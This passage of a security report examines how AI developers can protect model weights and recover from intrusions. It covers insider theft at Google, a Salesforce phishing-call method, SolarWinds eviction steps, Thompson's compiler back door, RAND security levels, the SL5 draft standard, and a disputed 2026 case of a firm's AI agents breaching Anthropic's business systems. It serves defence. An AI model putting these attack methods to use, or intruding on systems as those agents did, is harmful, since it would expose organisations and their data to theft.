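An access proxy can't distinguish an employee reading a document for work from one reading it to steal it. But NIST's definition of zero trust also includes giving people only the access they need and monitoring how they use it, and either measure could have reduced the loss. The public evidence doesn't establish whether Ding needed all of those pages for his job. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting that the files had been removed. Google seems to have done so late, since Ding took material for about 11 months and was still an employee eight months after that.

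For an AI developer, this is probably the most worrying of the three incidents. The thief had a valid account and wanted the technology for training AI models, and Google was by then one of the best-protected companies in the world.

The third incident is the one that zero trust should in principle have covered best. In June 2025 attackers took data from a Salesforce system in which Google kept contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses. Salesforce sells customer databases that run on its own cloud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) had described the attackers' method that same month, before Google disclosed in August that it was a victim as well:

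1. The attacker phones an employee and pretends to be from the IT department.
2. During the call, the attacker gets the employee to open the Salesforce page for connecting other programs, and to enter a code.
3. The code connects a program that the attacker controls, often an altered copy of Salesforce's own tool for exporting data.
4. The program copies the company's records.

Google has said only that the activity against its own system was similar, so some details may differ. A security key offers little protection against this method, because the employee is on the real Salesforce site and approves the connection herself. The attacker doesn't need to take over her account, so such a theft wouldn't contradict what Google said about phishing in 2018. Once connected, the program presumably gets its data directly from Salesforce, without going through Google's access proxy or using a device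 in Google's inventory.

Google's controls fell short of NIST's first tenet, which covers every data source. The company should have limited which programs could connect to its customer data and how much they could export. Google Threat Intelligence Group gives its readers much the same advice.

The damage was small compared with Aurora. Google said it cut off the attackers' access after a short time, and that they got basic business information, most of it public. At some other victims, the same group later used stolen passwords to enter accounts on other cloud services, but Google reported nothing similar. Google's other controls may have contained the intrusion, but the attackers may also have run out of time or wanted nothing else.

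### The perimeter still has uses

Google's security leaders still support perimeter defences. Heather Adkins, who ran the security team during Aurora, said in a Google podcast recorded on 11 November 2025 that "the hardened perimeter still has value", as long as a company also has strong controls inside the perimeter. She compared good security to a castle, which has a moat, several walls and a keep for the crown jewels.

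Adkins expects AI programs that carry out attacks by themselves to waste a lot of time on things that don't work, as human hackers do, so each further barrier helps. She also suggested strengthening the parts that most other protections depend on, such as the system that manages access. Her argument is a prediction, but it fits how BeyondCorp works in practice, since a filter still separates the network that employees' laptops use from the rest of Google.

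The Salesforce thefts show how a perimeter can still help. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises companies to accept Salesforce logins and connections only from their own networks and VPNs. This rule would have hindered the attackers, who mostly connected through a commercial VPN service. But BeyondCorp was designed to replace rules based on where a request comes from, and a company whose employees work from any café without a VPN would find this one hard to apply.

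## What does a rebuild remove when an intruder may still be inside, and what can it carry over?

A company that hardens its network in place has to find every foothold the intruder has, because the intruder can return through any it misses. A new environment spares the company that search, since malware and stolen accounts left in the old one do no harm there. But staff need code, data and computers to work in the new environment, and anything they bring across may bring the intruder too.

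A rebuild lets the company search only what it carries into the new network, instead of the whole old one. This is usually a smaller job, since the company chooses what to carry over but couldn't control where the intruder hid. It can still be very hard, because the company can't do without some of the riskiest items.

### When to evict the intruder

Perry and colleagues say incident responders generally agree that a company should understand an attack fully before evicting the attacker. They imagine a team that has found six compromised systems but doesn't know how the attacker got into any of them. The team takes all six offline to rebuild them. The attacker sees this from a seventh system and destroys whatever is still within reach. A spy might instead go quiet, leaving the team to believe it had succeeded.

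Perry and colleagues make an exception if the attacker is already stealing sensitive data or destroying systems. The company may then have to act on partial knowledge, though they say it should know how it will finish before it starts. This exception covers a lot of espionage, where the purpose is to steal sensitive data. Google faced the same choice in 2009, when its intruder was still collecting code several days after the first alarm.

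The response also has to stay secret. An attacker inside the network may be able to read email, calendars, bug reports and code changes, and needs access to only one responder's chat account to follow the whole plan. Perry and colleagues suggest setting up a new messaging system on newly bought machines, such as cheap Chromebooks, and using notecards on a wall until those are ready. CISA (2021) told US agencies not to discuss their plans on any compromised system. A company planning a new environment would need the same secrecy, because ordering a thousand laptops through its usual purchasing system could reveal the plan.

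CISA wrote that instruction after the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers hid malware in updates to Orion, a program that many organisations used to monitor their networks. For the worst-affected agencies, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets out steps to follow in a fixed order. In shortened form:

1. Work out which systems share logins or other trust with the affected servers, and look for the intruder there.
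2. Disconnect the network from the internet.
3. Reset the password of an account called krbtgt twice. Active Directory uses its key to protect login tickets and also remembers the previous password, so tickets forged with the old key could survive a single reset.
4. Remove the known malware, and reload network devices with firmware known to be good.
5. Reinstall every computer that the intruder altered.
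6. Change the passwords of administrators and everyone else, and the keys of network devices.
7. Restart all the computers, check that every step is complete, and reconnect.

CISA's *SolarWinds and AD/M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned that this process would take a network offline for several days. The process hardens the network in place, although its fifth step may rebuild a large part of the network.

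CISA says an agency may not need to reinstall a computer if the intruder read its data but left no sign of altering it. This saves a great deal of work, but the agency could miss a computer that the intruder altered without leaving signs. CISA was stricter about accounts. An agency that couldn't confirm that all its account activity was harmless had to assume that the intruder held the most powerful credentials on the affected server.

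### The server that reinfects every laptop

Suppose the intruder has compromised several laptops and the configuration server, which installs software and settings on all the company's laptops. The IT department wipes one of the compromised laptops and reinstalls its operating system. When the laptop starts, it contacts the configuration server, which installs the intruder's malware again. The department could rebuild every laptop this way without removing the intruder.

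Perry and colleagues would have the company first set up a quarantined network and install a fresh operating system on the server there. Staff would then configure the server by hand, because copying the old settings could bring back the intruder's changes. They would use it to set up laptops only after that. Investigators would also have to find out whether the old server had already sent altered settings to other machines.

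Recovery tools need the same check. If an intruder has put malicious code into the program that restores backups, the company has to repair that program before restoring anything.

Microsoft calls the general rule the clean source principle. Its *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* defines a "security dependency" of a system as anything that controls it, and requires every dependency to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. The laptops depend on the configuration server, which depends on its administrators' accounts, which depend on the computers where the administrators log in. Microsoft says most companies have many thousands of these dependencies, some of them circular.

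The principle means that nothing in the old environment may control anything in the new one. A new server that accepts logins from the old Active Directory breaks this rule even if its own disk is clean, because an intruder who controls the directory can log in. The principle also helps rank imports by risk. A plain text file that people only read is fairly safe, but a program is riskier because it runs with all the permissions of whoever starts it.

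### Images, backups and source code

Companies often set up servers from a system image, a master copy of a complete installation. An image made during the intrusion may contain malware, and an older one may still have the flaw that let the intruder in. It's safer to build a new image from original installation files. Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* advises administrators to check each downloaded file against the hash its vendor publishes. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the vendor computed the hash, but the vendor's copy could already have been compromised by then.

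Whether a backup is safe depends on when the intrusion began. A November 2009 backup of Google's systems would have been clean if the Aurora intruders first got in that December, but it might have held their changes if they had already been inside for a year, as former officials said. Perry and colleagues warn that by the time a company discovers an intrusion, it may have overwritten its last clean backup. Monitoring data sometimes show a sudden change that helps to date the start of the intrusion.

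Perry and colleagues say that if a company can't tell when the attacker made a change, it may have to rebuild large parts of its infrastructure from scratch, in parallel with the old. A new environment is therefore most attractive when the company knows least about the intrusion, but that is also when it knows least about what it can safely carry over.

A software company can't leave its source code behind. It can download open-source and commercial software again from the suppliers, but it probably has the only copies of its own code. Perry and colleagues describe an attacker who has been inside for over a month and has added code that takes two cents from every transaction. The team handling the source code has to find out when the change was made and whether a safe version exists. It also has to check that the attacker hasn't altered the version history, because otherwise it could be comparing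 the code with a forged record.

Source code can contain credentials too. Programmers sometimes store the keys for cloud services in their code or in settings files, where an intruder may have read them. The company should replace those keys before it uses the code in the new environment.

### A back door in the compiler

Clean source code can still produce a compromised program. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a program that a computer can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could add a back door that appears nowhere in the source:

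1. Thompson changed the source code of a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program and mistranslated it. The resulting program accepted a user's real password, but also a second one that Thompson knew.
2. He added another change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler it produced.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
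4. He deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler now showed no sign of the changes. But the compiler was written in its own language, so building a new one required the existing one, which put both changes back. Thompson had read of the idea in an Air Force review of an earlier operating system. He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and the group never detected it, according to David Wheeler's dissertation *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

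Wheeler's dissertation develops a check that uses a second, unrelated compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A is supposed to have been its own parent, meaning that its makers built it from source code *s* with a compiler that came from the same source. The check has three steps:

1. Compile *s* with the unrelated compiler T. This produces a new compiler, B.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with B. This produces C.
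3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If compile(*s*, X) stands for the program that compiler X makes from *s*, the check is whether compile(*s*, compile(*s*, T)) = A.

A and B are normally different files because different compilers made them. But if A is a faithful compilation of *s*, both behave as *s* specifies and should turn the same input into the same output. A should therefore be identical to C. If A contains Thompson's back door, C will lack it and the two won't match.

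T may be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect these two steps. To escape detection, an intruder would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, a large, widely used compiler, and another was a Lisp compiler with a deliberate back door, which the method detected.

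A company must first be able to reproduce A by the process that supposedly created it. Wheeler often found this impossible, since many organisations don't record everything that went into a program. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that source for back doors.

Wheeler's check doesn't cover the other tools that handle a program. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, put a similar back door into a utility that tidies up programs after compilation. The back door spread to almost every program in a complete Linux installer, without any change to the source code. A second compiler doesn't reveal it, because the same utility processes the programs on both sides of the comparison.

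The best defence is to start with very few precompiled programs and build everything else from readable source code. Malka and colleagues cite GNU Guix, a Linux system whose developers have cut this starting set to a few hundred bytes.

It's unclear how much an AI developer should worry about back doors that copy themselves. Malka and colleagues found few documented examples, and their own attack requires tampering with the first tools used to build a whole system. The SolarWinds attackers used a simpler method. Their malware ran on the build machine and rewrote a source file when the compiler started, so the finished product differed from the code in the repository. Building the same code on a clean machine would have left the back door out. A company can get much of this protection by downloading fresh copies of its compilers and other build tools and recompiling its own programs with them.

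The company would still have to replace the programs it built earlier. Perry and colleagues give the example of an intruder who alters a common software library on the build system. The company then has to identify everything it built while the library was compromised and find where each program is running. Build records like Google's make this much easier.

### Firmware, credentials and suppliers

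Malware in firmware can survive a new operating system, so Perry and colleagues advise that a sophisticated attack may call for reinstalling the firmware or even replacing the hardware. Joyner and colleagues explain that reinstalling can fail because some firmware installs its own updates, so a tampered version can block the update that would remove it. A company that moves its old servers into the new environment may bring in tampered firmware too, unless something like Google's Titan chip can check it. A large AI developer can afford to replace a few thousand laptops, but it may not be able to afford to replace all the servers in its data centres.

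Passwords and keys are easier to replace than hardware, so a new environment should start with new ones. But people tend to choose passwords in patterns, and Active Directory may keep scrambled copies of their earlier ones. An intruder who cracks "password2019" and "password2020" can guess the next, so it's safer to issue security keys as well. Intruders can also enrol their own login device in an employee's name, and CISA had agencies remove any devices they couldn't account for.

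The old and new environments will probably share suppliers. An organisation that left its network because of the SolarWinds attack and then installed the same Orion update in a new one would have let the attackers back in. Checking the update's hash would not have caught the malware, because it was already in the file when SolarWinds released it.

Microsoft treats a rigorous review of every component as optional and less urgent than its other advice, but considers it appropriate for organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers. Those organisations presumably include an AI developer worried about foreign intelligence services. The developer could reduce the amount of review needed by installing less software.

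### An engineer from an acquired company

People bring their devices and their access with them, and Microsoft believes an intruder got into its network this way in 2021. Microsoft had completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company, in April 2020. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that before the purchase, Storm-0558, the group that later read US officials' email, had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials that worked on that device. The group captured a login token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network as the engineer.

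The intrusion lasted from April to August 2021. The group opened documents on Microsoft's internal file-sharing system, and Microsoft concluded that the group was looking for information about logins and the management of Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft's account is right, the group kept its foothold on the engineer's device for about a year after the purchase before using it to enter the corporate network.

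Microsoft also thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the signing key that Storm-0558 used in 2023, because it knows of no other time the group was inside its network. That is weak evidence, since Microsoft could have missed another intrusion, and the Board noted that the company had produced no specific evidence for the link. The 2021 case is a good example of a compromised device entering a trusted network, but it doesn't explain how the key was stolen.

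Microsoft had a process for checking the companies it bought. It used monitoring tools to look for intruders where the risk and the terms of the deal allowed, but the Board concluded that the process had gaps. The equivalent mistake in a new environment would be to let an employee use a new account from their old laptop. Issuing new laptops prevents this, as long as nobody copies the contents of the old disk onto them, but it doesn't protect against an employee who is working for the intruder.

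### A separate forest for administrators

A company can also build a small new environment for its administrators and use it to control the old one. Microsoft used to recommend this design, which it called Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE). Under ESAE, a company creates a second Active Directory forest, which is a group of domains that trust one another. The new forest contains only the administrators' accounts and the computers they use for administration. Everyone else stays in the existing forest.

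The existing forest accepts accounts from the administrative forest, but not the other way around. An intruder who steals an administrator's account while it is in use in the existing forest can do great damage there, but can't use it to take over the administrative forest. Microsoft told customers to keep the administrative forest's servers on isolated networks without internet connections, and to install only what they needed on them.

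This follows the clean source principle where it matters most, and Microsoft considered it an advantage that the company didn't have to rebuild the rest of its network. It gives the administrators a cleaner place from which to look for footholds in the old forest, but it doesn't remove those footholds.

Microsoft no longer recommends this design by default. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* explains that the design is complex and expensive to run, and that it protects only the administrators of a company's own Active Directory servers, not those of its cloud services. Microsoft now prefers cloud-based controls, and its *Establish a privileged access strategy* advises companies to improve in phases and avoid "brittle or overly complex solutions". Microsoft sells many of the cloud services it recommends, so its advice calls for some caution, but it is right that the design doesn't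 protect cloud administrators.

Microsoft still accepts the design for some isolated networks that can't use cloud services, and sees no urgent need for existing users to retire it. It runs a similar system itself because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services around the world. So Microsoft seems to have changed its advice because a separate forest costs most customers too much for what it protects, not because the separation failed. A company with unusually valuable secrets and enough staff could reasonably still choose one.

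### The old environment and what has already left it

The old environment usually has to keep running while the company builds the new one. Perry and colleagues discuss a compromised database that is too important to switch off. The company can put it on its own network and restrict its traffic while staff clean the data and move it elsewhere. But if the move takes six months instead of two weeks, people might forget that the database was compromised and reconnect it. Perry and colleagues suggest putting conspicuous stickers on such machines and setting up an alert in case one reappears on the main network.

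Neither hardening the existing network nor building a new one can recover secrets that the intruder has already copied. Changing a stolen password or key helps only if the company knows, or is willing to assume, that the intruder has it. When the Board finished its review, it was still unclear whether Storm-0558 had taken any keys from Microsoft besides the one it used.

A company can't undo the theft of source code or model weights, even by replacing every machine it owns. If the intruder can still reach the weights in the old environment, each new model the company stores there is also at risk until the move is finished.

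## What secure environments do AI developers have or plan?

No major AI developer appears to have publicly described a new environment that it built on the assumption that its old one was compromised. The most detailed plan for a secure environment is a March 2026 draft standard by a non-profit group that consulted security staff at several AI companies. Under this standard, a developer would keep its most capable models on a network not connected to the internet.

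### How weights differ from the code stolen in 2009

The intruders who took Gaia's source code still had to find a flaw in it and exploit that flaw before Google's engineers fixed it. Someone who steals model weights can use the model as soon as they load it onto suitable computers. RAND, a US research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief otherwise needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

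Someone who steals a trained model pays only for the computing power to run it, because the developer has already paid for the training. RAND cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. The thief needs only one copy, and the developer can't recall it or change how it works.

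Encryption protects weights on a disk, but to run the model, an ordinary system decrypts them and loads them into memory so that a chip can compute with them. An intruder who controls the machine may be able to copy them from there. Developers load weights into memory constantly, because engineers train the model further, researchers study it and customers send it questions. Some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, according to a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*).

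Weights are also easier to restrict access to than source code. Engineers have to read code to work on it, but RAND points out that most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A program can run the model on their questions and return the answers without letting them copy the file.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The other advantage is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while the answers it produces are short. A developer can therefore put a device on the outgoing link that physically can't send data above a certain rate. If the weights have size *S* and the cap is *r*, copying them over the link takes at least *S*/*r*. With a cap of one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying one terabyte (10¹² bytes) takes at least a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

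The table shows how the cap affects the thief and the model's legitimate users, assuming each user receives 100 one-byte characters of plain text per second.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Users the link can serve at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 1,000,000 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 10,000 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 100 |

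A cap tight enough to stop a thief who works slowly is practical for a research team but not for a product with millions of users.

The protection a cap gives also depends on how long the intruder stays. The theft of Gaia reportedly took less than two days. At one megabyte per second, an intruder could send out about a sixth of a terabyte in two days. A year inside the network, which former officials alleged in Google's case, would allow 31 copies of the model. The intruder could also shrink the file first. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 makes the model somewhat less accurate but cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to about three.

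The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly disrupt legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Judging by the arithmetic, both sides could be right about different uses of a model.

A cap does very little to protect ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. These are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a thief may need only a conversation or a glance at a screen. They can also be very valuable. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

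Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. This interferes with daily work more than guarding one large file does, and they accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to a higher level than its ideas.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale of security levels that most discussions of protecting model weights now use. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, and described the security level a developer would need against each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

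| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, security keys for sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people |
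| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights, supervised access for everyone |

In confidential computing, the hardware keeps a program's data encrypted or isolated while the program runs, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

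Aurora would probably count as an SL4 threat. RAND's SL4 class includes state-backed groups that can run more than 100 such operations a year, and the Aurora intruders attacked at least 20 companies besides Google. The top class covers attacks on the handful of targets that a leading state cares about most, and an AI developer could well become one of them.

RAND includes zero trust in its scale from the start. It uses the four stages of CISA's zero-trust maturity model and expects a developer to reach the most advanced stage by SL4. SL5 adds the strictest kind of perimeter, a network cut off from the outside world. RAND therefore treats a design like BeyondCorp as necessary but far from sufficient for protecting weights against the most capable states.

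RAND also recommends independent layers of security, so that an intruder who defeats one still faces another. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

These benchmarks rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by sending the same attackers against systems at each level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

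RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. It also found that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

### A network with no outside connection

The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 to work out how a developer could reach the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They acknowledge help from the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, among others, but note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The list is therefore not evidence that these companies intend to build what the draft describes.

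They plan to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Their main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it, which makes an isolated network easier to accept.

The whole network would be air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network, but it could still cover several sites. Thiergart had warned in her 2025 talk that engineers wouldn't move to a data centre in the desert, and under the draft they could work from an office in San Francisco, for example, over an encrypted link. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

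Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring every room with access to this network to follow an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The adapted rules would ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and require shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off. Windows would be allowed only where safety codes require them. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort.

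The weights themselves stay in weight enclaves, small parts of the network with stricter rules. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to study how a protected model represents a certain idea, which requires direct access to its weights. Under the draft, her work would go roughly as follows:

1. She writes her code outside the enclave, on a computer connected to the isolated network. Nobody may write or try out code interactively inside the enclave.
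2. The code goes through testing, and the developer signs it cryptographically.
3. Two people authorise the operation if the developer has put it on its list of sensitive ones. At least one of them must be a specially vetted custodian.
4. The AI chips in the enclave check the signature and refuse to run anything unsigned. The weights reach the chips encrypted, and only the chips can decrypt them.
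5. Her results leave through a link with a hardware cap on its speed. If they are too large, she has to summarise them inside the enclave first.

An intruder who took over a researcher's computer could change her code, but would then have to get the change through testing and signing. The Aurora malware from 2009 would also have had trouble reaching its control server, since the network has no route to the internet. But this protection also slows down honest researchers. A programmer who normally fixes a mistake and tries again within a minute would have to repeat the testing and signing each time.

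The draft therefore allows faster work outside the enclaves. For example, an AI model can design and run its own experiments on confined machines with few privileges, without a full human review of the code.

### What the draft leaves unsolved

The cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption, but they haven't yet chosen a figure for the cap. They suggest ways to reduce outgoing data, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

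The same cap makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a courier who took a week to deliver a one-terabyte disk would still be faster than the link. But training across sites normally involves constant exchanges, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. They ask whether any long-distance connection can be secure enough against a capable state to justify relaxing the rule.

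Suitable chips are another problem. The draft requires a chip to keep its memory closed to its host computer, even if an intruder fully controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected area in the host's processor for this, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their products resist physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. New security features take years to design, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to approach chip makers early.

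An air-gapped network still needs training data, software and equipment from outside. Under the draft, developers would hold all incoming data in a separate staging area until it had been screened for material that could corrupt a model or the systems that use it, such as poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods can't reliably detect such material when the attacker is sophisticated. A developer moving out of a compromised network would have the same difficulty screening its own data.

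They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. Thiergart said in 2025 that US security clearances were too slow for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff were not US citizens. The draft uses five internal levels of vetting and monitoring instead. Two-person approval partly makes up for weak vetting, since a spy would need a colleague to cooperate or to approve a request without reading it.

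The draft covers training and internal use, and the public can't reach any part of its network, so a developer would need another way to sell access to a protected model. It could put a second copy on an ordinary network, but RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways thieves get around good security. RAND suggested developing special hardware that would keep the weights sealed while answering customers' requests. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a developer could keep serving a model at SL5 at all.

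This first version focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a mentor page for the MATS research training programme, the group is preparing the next version and working directly with leading AI companies on designs they could afford to build.

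Six months may be quick for a company that expects a future threat, but an intruder already in the network could steal a terabyte of weights about 15 times in that period through a link capped at one megabyte per second.

### A proposal for government-built data centres

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argued a year later in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't reach SL5 by themselves. Nevo reasoned that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and may fall behind competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't.

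Nevo proposed a national programme led by the White House, with three stages for the buildings:

1. The government studies what a data centre at SL5 would require, and whether it could convert an existing one.
2. The Defense Department or the Energy Department builds small pilot sites. These would run finished models but not train large new ones.
3. The government and industry build full-size centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships, like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

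The programme would also fund tools to find and fix software flaws and research into tamper-resistant chips. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with unpublished software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real insiders. These tests could supply some of the evidence that RAND's levels lack.

The pilot sites are the part most relevant to a developer that distrusts its own network. Nevo suggests that they could serve as emergency shelters for a model whose need for strong protection is discovered only after training. The developer could move the model's weights into one without first building its own secure data centre. But it would still have to train its next model elsewhere until the larger centres were ready.

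Nevo argues that preparing these options doesn't slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them straight away. This is reasonable for research and pilot sites, but less convincing for the full-size centres, which would compete with ordinary data centres for chips, power and builders.

### What developers say they do

Developers' public commitments are much less specific than the draft standard. Nevo examined two of them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned to protect models to SL2, a level that isn't meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, once they could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo read OpenAI's policy as committing it to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may do more than they promise and may have changed their policies since.

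Anthropic has been more specific about two of the measures in the draft. In May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic said these protections were aimed chiefly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It called the data limits preliminary and did not publish the rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

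Thiergart estimated in the same month that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some were well behind. Her estimate was informal, based on her dealings with the companies, and is now a year and a half old. She runs an organisation that exists to improve their security, which could make her assessment too harsh, but few outsiders have been as well placed to make one.

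The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the industry's best current practice falls short of SL5, and that developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. multipliercg's newsletter *Securing AI from exfiltration* says that security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, and that a separate group, Intelligence Security Lab, is working on highly secure computing clusters.

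All of these plans assume that attackers will try to get in, and RAND's SL3 already includes the assumption that they have unexpected access. No public plan treats the company's present network as beyond recovery and builds a replacement that doesn't depend on it. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because one that suspected an intruder would have good reason to keep its plans secret.

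### Two incidents in October 2026

The security start-up Cathedral announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents got in through business software from other companies and reached sales, personnel and IT systems. Cathedral said the agents could reach salary records and internal messages.

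Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). The company said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed security research standards.

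Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the incident. Cathedral sells security, and *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) links it to DOGE, the US government cost-cutting project that Musk once led. Musk's own AI company competes with Anthropic. Anthropic would like customers to believe that the damage was small. But both agree that outsiders got in through third-party software, as thieves did when they got Google's customer data from Salesforce in 2025.

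If Anthropic's account is right, the incident shows some benefit from keeping weights separate from business systems. Nobody has reported that the agents tried to reach the weights, so the incident doesn't show how well they were protected. Intruders can also use internal messages to reach something more valuable. The Aurora intruders may have used a staff directory to find the developers of Gaia, and an intruder who reads an AI developer's internal messages might learn who can approve access to its weights.

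In the second incident, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

The accusation, if true, would illustrate the risk that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, since a limit on outgoing data can't stop someone from recording a conversation. The draft standard bans microphones from rooms connected to the isolated network, but executives also discuss research plans in ordinary meeting rooms, where the ban wouldn't apply.

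## Should an AI developer build a new environment or harden the one it has?

An AI developer that suspects an intruder should start hardening its existing environment immediately, because even a fast rebuild leaves the intruder in place for months. Building something new is usually worthwhile too, starting with a weight enclave. The case for moving the whole company is much less clear, and depends mostly on how long the new environment takes to build and whether a second search of the old network would find what the first one missed.

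### Four courses of action

| Course | What it assumes about existing compromise | Time | Cost to research | Main way of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening in place | Investigators can find every foothold | Weeks to months | Low, apart from some days offline | The intruder returns through a foothold nobody found |
| Gradual zero-trust migration | Nobody is inside, or a separate effort will evict them | Years | Low and spread out | An intruder moves across on a healthy-looking laptop |
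| Weight enclave beside the old office network | The office network may be compromised, but what enters the enclave is clean | Months to about two years | Moderate, mostly for people who work directly with weights | Research ideas leak from the office network, or altered code enters the enclave |
| Separate environment for research and staff | Anything the company hasn't checked may be compromised | One to three years, perhaps more | High for nearly everyone | The move comes too late, or staff bring the intruder along |

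The times are rough judgements, except for Google's migration, which did take years. A developer can also combine these approaches, for example by using zero trust inside a new environment.

Google removed its intruders before it moved its staff. A developer with a live intrusion can't wait for a zero-trust migration to solve it, because the migration does not remove intruders.

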